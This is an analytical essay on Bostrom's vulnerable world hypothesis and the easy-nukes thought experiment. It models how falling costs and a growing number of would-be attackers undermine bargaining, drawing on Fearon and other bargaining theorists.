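# Bargaining when individuals can cause mass destruction

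## The easy-nukes thought experiment and the argument built on it

"Easy nukes" is a thought experiment about a world in which almost anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*, to ask whether civilization as now organized could survive an invention that let individuals cause mass destruction. So far only a few governments have had nuclear weapons, and they can threaten one another, sign treaties and inspect each other's arsenals. It is much harder to picture millions of private people bargaining this way, and it matters a good deal whether such bargaining would be impossible or only harder.

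The worry predates Bostrom's paper. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself. The EA Forum's online encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites the speech as a precedent. Russell was thinking of war between states and wanted to abolish it, whereas Bostrom's scenario doesn't require a war. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) said he knew of no in-depth analysis of the idea before Bostrom's.

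### If a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery

The story starts from real events. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, who had dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that making enough of either one is hard and costs a great deal. Bostrom changes this one fact and imagines Szilard realizing that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, would be enough to make a bomb.

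Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but few physicists will agree to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Meanwhile, physics keeps advancing, and before long any inventive science student could make the same discovery.

He and Albert Einstein take the matter to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The imagined government tries to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, rather than starting the Manhattan Project as the real one did. It cannot explain the ban in any detail without giving the secret away. Even if the ban survives in the courts, universities have to close their physics departments, and the expelled students and professors speculate about the reason. Some guess correctly, and a few of those tell colleagues to impress them or publish because they think the ban is wrong. Employees reveal information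 by accident, spies carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries discover it themselves. Bostrom notes that when each of many people has some independent chance of acting alone, the chance that at least one of them will act approaches certainty as their number grows. Here the act is publishing a secret, but the same reasoning applies to using the weapon.

The remaining option is to control the ingredients. Civilization couldn't function without metal, but the government could ban glass production and confiscate windowpanes, batteries and magnets. The public would probably let it try after mushroom clouds had risen over a few cities. Pieces of glass would still remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would have hidden their batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, revanchists and people who just want to "see what would happen" would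 destroy many cities. Survivors would leave urban areas and give up electricity and glass. The authorities would punish possession of forbidden materials with measures such as execution on the spot. They would also pay informants large rewards, raid private homes often and monitor digital life continuously.

Bostrom calls this outcome optimistic. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse, and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put together another bomb from what is left in the ruins. Even then, people would remember how to make the bombs, or later physicists would rediscover it, and the danger would return once people could again make sheet glass and generate electricity.

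Actual history went differently, which Bostrom attributes largely to luck in how hard the bomb is to make, and partly to treaties and anti-proliferation efforts. When he wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group was known to have ever had one. The figure of nine understates how many people could have started a nuclear attack. Bostrom cites the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who claims that the United States delegated launch authority several rungs down its chain of command for a significant part of the Cold War. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases". In both cases, these people were government officers and officials, not members of the general public.

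Nielsen illustrates this luck with some cost figures. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, yet the energy released by a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. One modern American bomb, the B83, costs roughly $8,000 per kiloton, including research and development but not upkeep. The energy was therefore not what made the project expensive. Nielsen argues that nobody could have known in advance that such a large effort would be necessary, and that a cheaper process might have existed, or might exist now, without anyone knowing.

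### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

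Three features make up that condition, and the present world has all of them:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means monitoring people and intervening before an attack takes place. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
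- Motives are diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, and some would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom's name for these last is the "apocalyptic residual".

In international relations, "anarchy" usually means the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom also applies the term to individuals. Even highly functional states fail to prevent some murders, and he regards this as a degree of anarchy. Societies have been able to tolerate it because one murderer can ordinarily kill only a few people.

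Bostrom also defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen percent of the population is now over a billion people, and is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years. Both thresholds are still far less severe than human extinction. Bostrom chose them to identify when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in how people are governed. He presumes that even someone deeply suspicious of surveillance would accept a large increase in it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

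Easy nukes is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, one way in which the hypothesis could be true. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone would very probably devastate civilization for as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. Bostrom also describes a different type of vulnerability, in a "safe first strike" world where a nuclear power could destroy its rival's arsenal and escape retaliation, so ordinary fear would push governments to attack before the other side did. That danger comes from the incentives of a handful of powerful actors, and a change of attitude in even a few states would help a good deal. With easy nukes, the danger comes from the number of people who could use the weapon, even though hardly anyone has a reason to.

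### How ease and harm trade off

A weapon does not have to be both trivially easy and world-ending to create a Type-1 vulnerability. The more harm a single use does, the less easy that use needs to be. Bostrom illustrates this with three variations on the story.

In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Bostrom has no doubt that this would be a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not be a civilizational vulnerability, since the great majority of cities could well escape destruction. Still, he thinks a well-funded terrorist organization, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001, would become considerably more dangerous.

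In "moderately easy bio-doom", five people still work for a year, but they produce a biological weapon that could kill billions in one use, which meets the threshold. One group anywhere would need to succeed only once, and Bostrom expects that civilization in the semi-anarchic default condition would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have chosen to use them.

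The original easy-nukes story is at the other end of this trade-off. One person with a cheap bomb could not devastate civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and taking them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be very hard. Bostrom claims that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. They would not need to coordinate or know of one another, which is why a small, scattered minority can matter so much.

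The vulnerability in the easy-nukes case would end if someone found an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if society lost the ability to produce them. Otherwise, the world would stay vulnerable permanently, and its safety would depend on changes to policing, governance or motives.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the real world is vulnerable in this sense, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it isn't. In a November 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson was skeptical that small groups have in fact been gaining destructive power. Nielsen approves of leaving the matter open, because a question can be worth asking before anyone knows the answer. Nielsen also offers a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely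 unlikely ever to discover capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now.

### From vulnerability to bargaining

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version for the magazine *Aeon*, he and van der Merwe also conclude that policing and global governance are the two remaining options.

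Bostrom also considers narrower measures, such as censorship, control of materials and deterrence. Deterrence comes closest to bargaining, because it threatens to punish an act but leaves the choice to the other party. He judges it inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies, because some members of the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even if they were certain the police would catch them.

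Bostrom does not consider separate deals with the people who have the weapon, yet a deal might satisfy some of the motives he lists. An extortionist threatens a city in order to get something, and a person who wants revenge for a perceived injustice might, in some cases, settle for redress. It is much less clear what anyone could offer a nihilist or a person acting on a delusion. The case for control therefore has a gap, since someone could accept everything Bostrom says about deterrence and still hope that deals with enough of the dangerous people would make mass surveillance unnecessary. The argument that follows is meant to close that gap. It uses "holder" for a person or group able to cause a catastrophe without anyone else's help.

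1. The cost of mass destruction can fall to what individuals or small groups can afford, counting skill, time and access to materials as well as money.
2. Among enough holders, some will use the weapon.
3. Separate bargains with all of the holders are impossible.
4. What remains is to satisfy nearly everyone, so that very few holders want to attack, or to prevent the attack by control.

Premises 1 and 2 are Bostrom's. He presents the fall in cost as a possibility that nobody can rule out, and illustrates it with easy nukes. He supports premise 2 by arguing that any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, so in a large enough population some almost certainly will. He suggests that more than one person in a million may be undeterrable, and adds that the first attack would make the idea familiar everywhere. For easy nukes, "some"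 has to mean hundreds of attackers, while for moderately easy bio-doom one is enough.

Premise 3 comes from bargaining theory, which political scientists have developed largely to explain wars between states. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) starts from the observation that war is destructive and risky, so states have reason to negotiate instead. The common explanation for why they sometimes fight anyway is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. This explanation assumes a small number of known parties who can negotiate with each other. Premise 3 concerns what happens when there are millions of parties, most of whom have never made themselves known.

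The first half of premise 4 is also an addition to Bostrom. It replaces separate deals with a general offer, made to everyone in advance, whether or not they threaten anything. This differs from the change of motives that Bostrom doubts would work, because a general offer tries to satisfy the wants people already have. The second half comes from Bostrom, who argues that if a weapon's ingredients were everywhere, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. To illustrate how far that might go, he describes a monitoring device around every person's neck.

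## How many people would use such a weapon

Premise 1 is about how many people could cause a catastrophe alone, and premise 2 is about how likely each of them is to try. The number of people able to cause one could grow by a factor of millions if a technology became cheap enough. Their willingness to try probably changes more slowly, but nobody has measured it.

### Cost and the number of holders

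The number of people who could afford to cause a given level of harm, such as killing a million people, rises as the cost falls. At the highest costs, only a few governments could afford it. At lower costs, large companies and very rich families could too, and the number rises steeply once the cost comes within reach of ordinary incomes.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described such a curve in 1965, in a passage that *Doomsday on the Cheap* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes at length. Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that could destroy the world and asked how the outlook would depend on its price. At $10, he thought destruction was almost inevitable, whether it took minutes or years. A price of hundreds of thousands of dollars would hardly help, because enough blackmailers and psychopaths could still find the money. At several million or tens of millions, the outlook would be much better,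 though still "very dark", and it would improve again if the price rose another 10 to 100 times. Kahn estimated that a real machine would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, which only the largest nations could afford.

The number of very rich people gives a rough idea of how many private buyers could afford an expensive weapon today. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts about two dozen people and families with $50 billion, 228 with $10 billion and 2,755 with $1 billion. If the price fell from $50 billion to $1 billion, the number of possible private buyers would therefore grow more than a hundredfold. This estimate is crude, since few people would spend a whole fortune on a weapon and poorer people can pool their money.

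Money is also not the only barrier. Wellerstein points out that some dangerous work in biology needs little money but about a decade of specialized experience. Where materials are cheap, the main barrier left is knowledge, and he says this is why computer viruses are everywhere and atomic bombs are not. An AI system that supplied the knowledge could therefore let more people have such a weapon even if prices stayed the same. Prices can also fall very fast. Reading a human genome cost about $10 million at the start of 2008 and about $10,000 four years later. The same thousandfold fall would take Kahn's machine from the price range he called very dark to the one he called hopeless.

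### Whether the cost has been falling

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues in *Strategic Terrorism* (2013) that the cost of mass killing has already collapsed. For most of history, he says, a deadlier weapon needed a larger industry behind it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and was comparable in manpower and capital to the entire prewar American car industry. Only a few large states could afford such weapons, and each had a great deal to lose from retaliation. Myhrvold thinks modern biology has broken the link between cost and lethality, so that a small trained team, or even one person, could kill more people than a nuclear bomb. He called the creation of such biological weapons by 2033 a virtual certainty.

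Myhrvold also expects small groups to use such weapons if they get them. He argues that al-Qaeda had goals at least as ambitious as the Soviet Union's and much less to fear from a counterattack. Loose movements have no single leader who could forbid an attack that would hurt the cause. He adds that smaller groups may have crazier goals, which he calls the "craziness factor".

His evidence that they could do it is mostly laboratory research and conversations with biologists about what a skilled team might achieve. Results that professionals get in a well-equipped laboratory don't show that amateurs could make a working weapon. Forecasts of this kind also have a poor record. The political scientist Mueller noted in *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005) that people had been warning since 1947 that small groups might build nuclear weapons. In 1961 the novelist C. P. Snow said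 it was certain that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Mueller also cites Graham Allison's judgment that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not in the following decade, which passed without one.

Robin Hanson objects in the Overcoming Bias post that he has yet to see a data series showing an increase in the damage small groups can do with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) offers something like a series for the number of people one person could harm: perhaps 5 with a rock, 100 with a bomb a few centuries ago, 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945, and almost 5 billion in a nuclear winter today. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and the two largest describe damage by governments, not individuals. Nobody could have destroyed Hiroshima without the Manhattan Project's workforce, so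 the series for individuals stops at 100.

Hanson also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people now than 2,000 years ago. Hanson quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg too, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. His analysis was a short social media post, not a full study, but it is closer to a measurement than anything Myhrvold provides, and it is evidence against Myhrvold's claim as a description of the past.

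It counts for less against premise 1, which only requires that the cost *can* fall. A single discovery would be enough, and it might not be predictable from the earlier trend. Nielsen calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin": simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable ways to cause a catastrophe. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, a former physics and chemistry teacher who said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which normally smothers fire, and sands of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet, because burning magnesium can draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this case.

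Nielsen argues that such an easy method could exist even though it has never occurred by chance. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, whereas a person who understands the physics can search in the right place. He concedes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. Inventing a recipe for ruin would refute the opposite view but would not show that the invention was nearly inevitable. Premise 1 is therefore possible, but the historical record makes it neither likely nor unlikely, so the argument has to be read as conditional on the cost falling.

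### From holders to attacks

Let N be the number of holders, and p the average chance that a holder attempts a catastrophic attack in a given year. The expected number of attempts per year is N × p. The chance that a single holder refrains is 1 − p. If holders decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table sets p at one in a million. Its last column shows the number of years until the chance of at least one attempt reaches 50%, which is roughly 0.7 / (N × p).

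| Holders (N) | Expected attempts per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.000009 | about 0.001% | about 77,000 years |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% | about 70 years |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% | about 8 months |
| 100 million | 100 | practically 100% | about 2.5 days |

With a million holders the chance is 63% and not 100%, because an average of one attempt a year leaves some years with none and others with several. The first row has as many holders as there are nuclear states, but it doesn't measure the risk of nuclear war, because governments have rivals and go through crises, and their p may be far above one in a million. The lower rows help explain why Kahn thought a modest rise in price would be useless. Even if it cut the number of holders from 100 million to 10 million, there would still be ten expected attempts a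 year.

The physician John Sotos used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long technical civilizations survive. He assumed that holders act independently, that their number stays constant and that the first use always ends civilization. His probability is somewhat broader than p, since it includes accidents and incompetence. To approximate the number of people who might one day be able to misuse biotechnology in this way, he counted people who had written five or more papers in a broad area of genetics between 2008 and 2015, and found almost 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* calculates that with this many holders, and a probability of one in a million per holder per year, civilization would have a median lifespan of 3.8 years. If the holders were instead the 2,755 people and families with a billion dollars,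 the median would be 251 years.

Sotos's own examples use lower probabilities. With 10,000 holders and an annual chance of one in ten million each, the risk of civilization ending reaches 1% in about ten years. With a million holders, keeping the risk to 1% over the same period would require an annual chance below one in a billion each, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". If the number of holders grows by 1% a year, a civilization's median lifespan falls from 600 years to about 190.

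These lifespans depend heavily on the formula's inputs. Publishing five papers in genetics does not make someone able to end civilization, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people do the relevant engineering today. The assumption that one use is always fatal matters even more. An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos set out to generalize, has ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of launching an attack that kills half the population. Those figures imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, yet humanity lasts 8,000 years on average in that model, presumably because each attack also kills half of the potential attackers.

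Easy nukes would have to destroy hundreds of cities to reach Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, so the expected number of attempts matters more than the chance of at least one. If every attempt succeeded, a million people with the weapon would destroy about one city a year, which would be horrifying but well short of that threshold. A hundred million would reach it within a few years.

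Holders' decisions would be correlated, because the same wars, panics and ideologies would affect many of them at once. Suppose there are a million holders, and p, each holder's chance of attempting an attack in a given year, is one in ten million in nine years out of ten and about nine in a million in the tenth. The average p is still one in a million, so the long-run number of attempts is the same as if p were constant at that level. But the chance of at least one attempt in a randomly chosen year drops from 63% to about 19%, because most attempts happen in the bad years, at about nine per bad year. If a single attack ends civilization, this bunching is an improvement. With a weapon like easy nukes it is probably worse, because the police and hospitals would have to deal with many attacks at once.

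Imitation is a different kind of correlation, because it adds attacks. If each attack inspires r further attacks on average, imitation multiplies the total by 1 / (1 − r). The total doubles when r is 0.5 and grows tenfold when r is 0.9. Once r reaches one, attacks can continue until the willing holders run out or somebody stops them. Imitation doesn't change the chance of the first attack, so it hardly matters when a single use of the weapon is enough to cause mass destruction. Like Bostrom, Myhrvold expects one attack to encourage others, because competition for news coverage pushes terrorists to outdo one another. Mueller is more doubtful. When he wrote, ten years after Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, nobody had copied the attack.

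### How many would be willing

One in a million is a convenient figure for p, but little evidence supports it. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would be at least 8,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people, but he offers no data. His guess is also about a share of the population, whereas p is a yearly rate. If all 8,000 got the weapon and used it within a year, p would be one in a million for that year, but it would be about one in ten million if their attacks were spread evenly over ten years.

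Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, found surprisingly little discussion among existential risk researchers of who these individuals might be. In a later reply to Bostrom, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, because experiences turn people into members of it. He proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalize a significant fraction of them. If so, p depends partly on how governments behave, including how they try to prevent attacks.

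Airline pilots may be the closest real case, since each of them can kill a hundred or more people without help. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the crash of a China Eastern jet that March, if confirmed as deliberate, would be the fourth murder-suicide by a pilot since 2013, bringing the deaths to 554. That total includes a Mozambique Airlines crash in 2013, which killed 33 people, the Germanwings crash of 2015, which killed 150, and evidently Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which vanished in 2014 with 239 people aboard and whose loss remains unexplained. Bloomberg (2026) reported that American investigators found someone had deliberately cut off the fuel to both of the China Eastern jet's engines at 29,000 feet, but China has not released a final report.

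Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* cites an industry estimate of 601 million airline flights between 2004 and June 2022. Four cases in that period are about one per 150 million flights. If each flight has two pilots and a pilot makes about 300 flights a year, the total is about 4 million years of pilots' work. That gives about one case per million pilots per year, or half that if only the Germanwings and Mozambique cases count.

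The match with the figure in the table is largely a coincidence, so relying on it would be a mistake. Airlines select and examine their pilots, so the general public might have a higher rate. But a pilot needs no preparation, while building even an easy weapon takes time, during which a person can change their mind. Many suicidal pilots also harm nobody else. BNN Bloomberg's *Intentional crashes by pilots remain a rare form of air disaster* counts 24 suicides by pilots or passengers since 1950, including the September 11 attacks, and says that many involved small aircraft and killed only the pilot.

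Surveys of violent thoughts give much higher numbers. Gizmodo's *Here's How Many Americans Have Ever Thought About Shooting Someone Else* describes a 2025 poll of roughly 7,000 adults in which 3.3% had seriously thought about shooting another person in the past year. About 0.6% said they had taken a gun to a specific place intending to shoot someone. Yet Myhrvold puts the American murder rate for 2011 below five per 100,000 people. The comparison is loose, partly because the years differ, but it suggests that hundreds of people consider such an act for each one who kills. Estimating p from reported thoughts would therefore make it far too high.

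Large terrorist attacks are much rarer. Mueller counts fewer than twenty in the twentieth century that killed more than a hundred people. With an average world population of around 3 billion, that is less than one attack a year for every ten billion people. But almost nobody had the means to carry out such an attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would have done it if they could.

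The best-known lone attackers did not try to kill as many people as possible. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had a doctorate in mathematics and sent bombs for nearly two decades, but killed only three people. Myhrvold notes that Kaczynski opposed advanced technology and kept to simple devices. The scientist investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had rare expertise, yet the letters warned recipients to seek treatment.

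None of this measures willingness to kill millions. Murderers usually have particular victims in mind, suicidal pilots want to die, and most terrorists hope to win over or frighten people who will still be alive afterwards. People who want nothing less than the end of civilization have never had the means to cause it, so they appear in the statistics as lesser criminals or not at all. The true value of p could be well below or well above one in a million.

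Small errors in estimating how many people would use such a weapon might not matter much. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with the next such technology would take one attacker or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people shifts it by about a third of a power of ten, which is 5% to 10% of a range that spans three to six powers of ten. A thousandfold error would matter a great deal, and the evidence does not rule one out.

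Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people would be willing to use such a weapon. According to Mueller, the sect had about 300 scientists and an estimated budget of $1 billion, and hoped to set off an apocalyptic war. It reportedly tried to use biological weapons at least nine times in five years without killing anyone or even being noticed. Mueller takes such failures as a sign that terrorism may never become dramatically more destructive, and he stresses that policy should consider what terrorists can do as well as what they intend. His evidence is strong for a world in which hardly anyone has such a weapon. It gives much less reason to expect restraint if such weapons become cheaper, because Aum's members had already decided to use one but lacked one that worked.

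## Why bargaining can work with a few holders and fails with many

Premise 3 is that separate bargains with all of the holders are impossible. But according to bargaining theory, if fighting would harm both of two parties, there is normally some deal that both would prefer to it. The premise therefore depends on something changing as the number of holders grows.

### Two states and $100

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagined two states bargaining over $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus the $20). This $30 is a side's reservation value, the least it will accept in a deal. The two reservation values add up to $60, which leaves $40 to spare. Any division that gives each side more than $30 is better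 for both than fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

The spare $40 is what the war would have cost the two sides together. Uneven armies don't change this. If one side had an 80% chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to it and nothing to the other, so a deal would give the stronger side between $60 and $100. In general, let the prize be 1, let w be side A's chance of winning, and let war cost the two sides a and b. Their reservation values are w − a and 1 − w − b, which add up to 1 − a − b, less than the prize as long as war costs anything.

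Fearon's result depends on a few assumptions. The sides must be able to divide the prize finely or make up the difference with payments. They can't enjoy fighting for its own sake, and they can't be gamblers who would rather risk everything than take a sure half. Fearon thinks this last description may fit Hitler but few other leaders. These assumptions seem reasonable for governments, but they are much less reasonable for the apocalyptic residual, some of whom want the destruction itself.

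Wars happen anyway, and Fearon gives two main reasons. One is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both sides were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both $80. They could in principle share what they know and agree on each side's chance of winning. But each wants a good deal, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide it.

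Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win and thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army, but it could not use this knowledge to win concessions. Russia had no reason to believe claims without evidence, and revealing Japan's plan would have made it less likely to work.

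Talk alone doesn't solve the problem. In Fearon's model, when a state can make an announcement without sacrifice or risk, the other side's demand stays the same whatever it hears, because a weak state would announce the same thing as a strong one. A credible signal has to involve some sacrifice or risk, as mobilizing troops does, and sending it can itself raise the risk of war. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) models two parties who agree on how likely each is to win but don't know how much fighting would hurt the other. Their bargaining is least likely to break down when force would produce roughly the division that already exists.

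Fearon's second reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. He describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because the loser is dead and can't retaliate. States are in a similar position when striking first brings a large enough advantage, or when one of them is growing stronger and can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but finds them a less convincing cause of war, since states can usually take turns or offer something else in exchange. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are also commitment problems.

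### Bargaining by destruction

In Fearon's model, states either settle or fight. In practice, a party can also destroy some of what is at stake while the talks continue, as when a terrorist kills one hostage and keeps the others. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, modeled this for two parties who take turns. On each turn, a party may destroy a small part of the set of possible outcomes and propose one of those that remain. It does best to destroy the outcomes its opponent likes most. If both kept doing this, the set would shrink until a single remaining outcome was the best available for both. Both can work out that outcome in advance and neither gains by waiting, so they settle on it in the first round.

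The deal two parties reach depends on how much each can destroy. The possible outcomes form an area on a graph, where each axis shows one party's gain and the origin is the result of no deal. If the parties have equal power to destroy, they settle at the point on the area's outer edge where a line from the origin divides the area in half. If they are dividing $100, the area is a triangle and each party gets $50. If one can destroy three times as much per turn as the other, the line splits the triangle three to one and the stronger party gets $75.

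In this model, two parties with terrible weapons reach a deal as quickly as two parties with mild ones. But this holds only if each party knows exactly how much the other can destroy. Dasgupta and Maskin expect some destruction when the parties don't know this exactly, and they suggest that strikes and other breakdowns are partly a way to find out. If the weapon is a nuclear bomb, finding out this way could destroy a city.

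### What nuclear states have that individuals lack

Bargaining between nuclear states has come with serious risks, but four features make it manageable:

- They are few. Nine states form only 36 pairs, so each can study all the others closely.
- They are identifiable. A government knows whom to approach with an offer and whom to threaten, and it can watch for costly signals such as troop movements.
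- They last. Fearon notes that even cheap statements can carry weight if the same parties deal with each other often enough to build reputations.
- They have something to lose. Every nuclear state has cities, territory and a population that a rival could attack, so war is costly for all of them.

Negotiating with many holders would be much easier than finding them. If a government spent an hour negotiating with each of a million holders, one negotiator would need about 500 years, but a thousand negotiators could finish in six months. A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by testing it, and its rivals still can't easily take the weapon away. An individual who offers proof, however, invites arrest. Holders with a real weapon would have good reason to stay hidden, much as Japan had good reason to hide its plans in 1904, while people with no weapon could claim to have one.

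Both sides would find it hard to commit to a deal. A holder who hands over a bomb still knows how to build another. A government that has promised amnesty has a strong incentive to break its promise once the bomb is gone. Courts enforce ordinary contracts, but the threat of punishment would not deter every holder.

Some armed groups are closer to states in these respects. In *Liberty and Armageddon*, a chapter written after the September 11 attacks, Michael Ignatieff contrasts loners with movements that fight for the independence of a particular people. Members of such a movement may be willing to die, but they answer to the people they claim to represent, who would also suffer the retaliation. He thinks it is safe to assume, though by no means certain, that this would keep them from using weapons of mass destruction. His example is Palestinian suicide bombers. If they used such a weapon,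 it would kill many Palestinians and expose others to Israeli retaliation.

Loners have no population to protect. According to Ignatieff, some want fame and hope to live to enjoy it, so they might be content with the publicity that a threat would bring. He thinks the most dangerous kind is a nihilist who cares nothing for fame and wants to destroy everyone, including himself, and that nothing could deter such a person.

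Ignatieff also considers al-Qaeda and cults such as Aum Shinrikyo undeterrable, although they are organizations. Al-Qaeda wanted to punish the United States rather than govern a country, and the likely consequences for Afghans did not restrain the attackers who had trained in Afghanistan. Pressure on states that shelter terrorists sometimes works, and Ignatieff cites Libya as a success. But he estimates that 10 to 15 of the world's 190 or so states may be too weak or divided to keep terrorists out.

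This account relies on a few cases and on Ignatieff's reading of people's motives, but it suggests that a negotiation can have far fewer parties than the number of people involved. A movement with 10,000 members counts as one party if its leaders control the weapons and can speak for everyone. Once each member can build a weapon alone, the leaders can no longer be sure of keeping the promises they make.

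### Adding up the reservation values

A deal that includes every holder can exist only if their reservation values add up to no more than the total available. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cooperative Games* describes the case of two people splitting a dollar when each has another option. If those options are worth more than a dollar in total, no split can satisfy both.

With 1,000 holders and a total of 100 to divide, a deal is possible only if the average reservation value is at most 0.1. If each holder would accept 0.05, their claims add up to 50, which leaves 50 for the rest of society. If each insists on 0.2, the claims add up to 200, and no negotiating skill can produce a deal. A few demanding holders can also make a deal impossible. If 990 holders would accept 0.01 each but the other ten insist on 10 each, the claims add up to 109.9. The actual limit on claims is below 100, because the rest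 of society won't agree to a deal that leaves it worse off than refusing.

The claims can add up to less than the total even when there are many holders. In Fearon's example, one side's chance of winning is the other side's chance of losing, so the two chances add up to one. If 1,000 parties fought a costly war over a single prize, their chances of winning would still add up to one. Because of the war's costs, their reservation values would add up to less than the prize, which would leave them a bargaining range too.

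Esteban and Sákovics reach a similar conclusion in *Endogenous bargaining power*. They show that under fairly general conditions, any number of fully informed parties will reach a single efficient agreement by settling part of the dispute at a time. In their example, two siblings have inherited ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven euros and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. The siblings can agree on those three euros now, which leaves seven to divide. A fight over the seven would also be wasteful and would again give the stronger sibling twice as much, so they can agree on part of that as well. By repeating this step, they end up sharing all ten euros in a ratio of two to one, without a fight.

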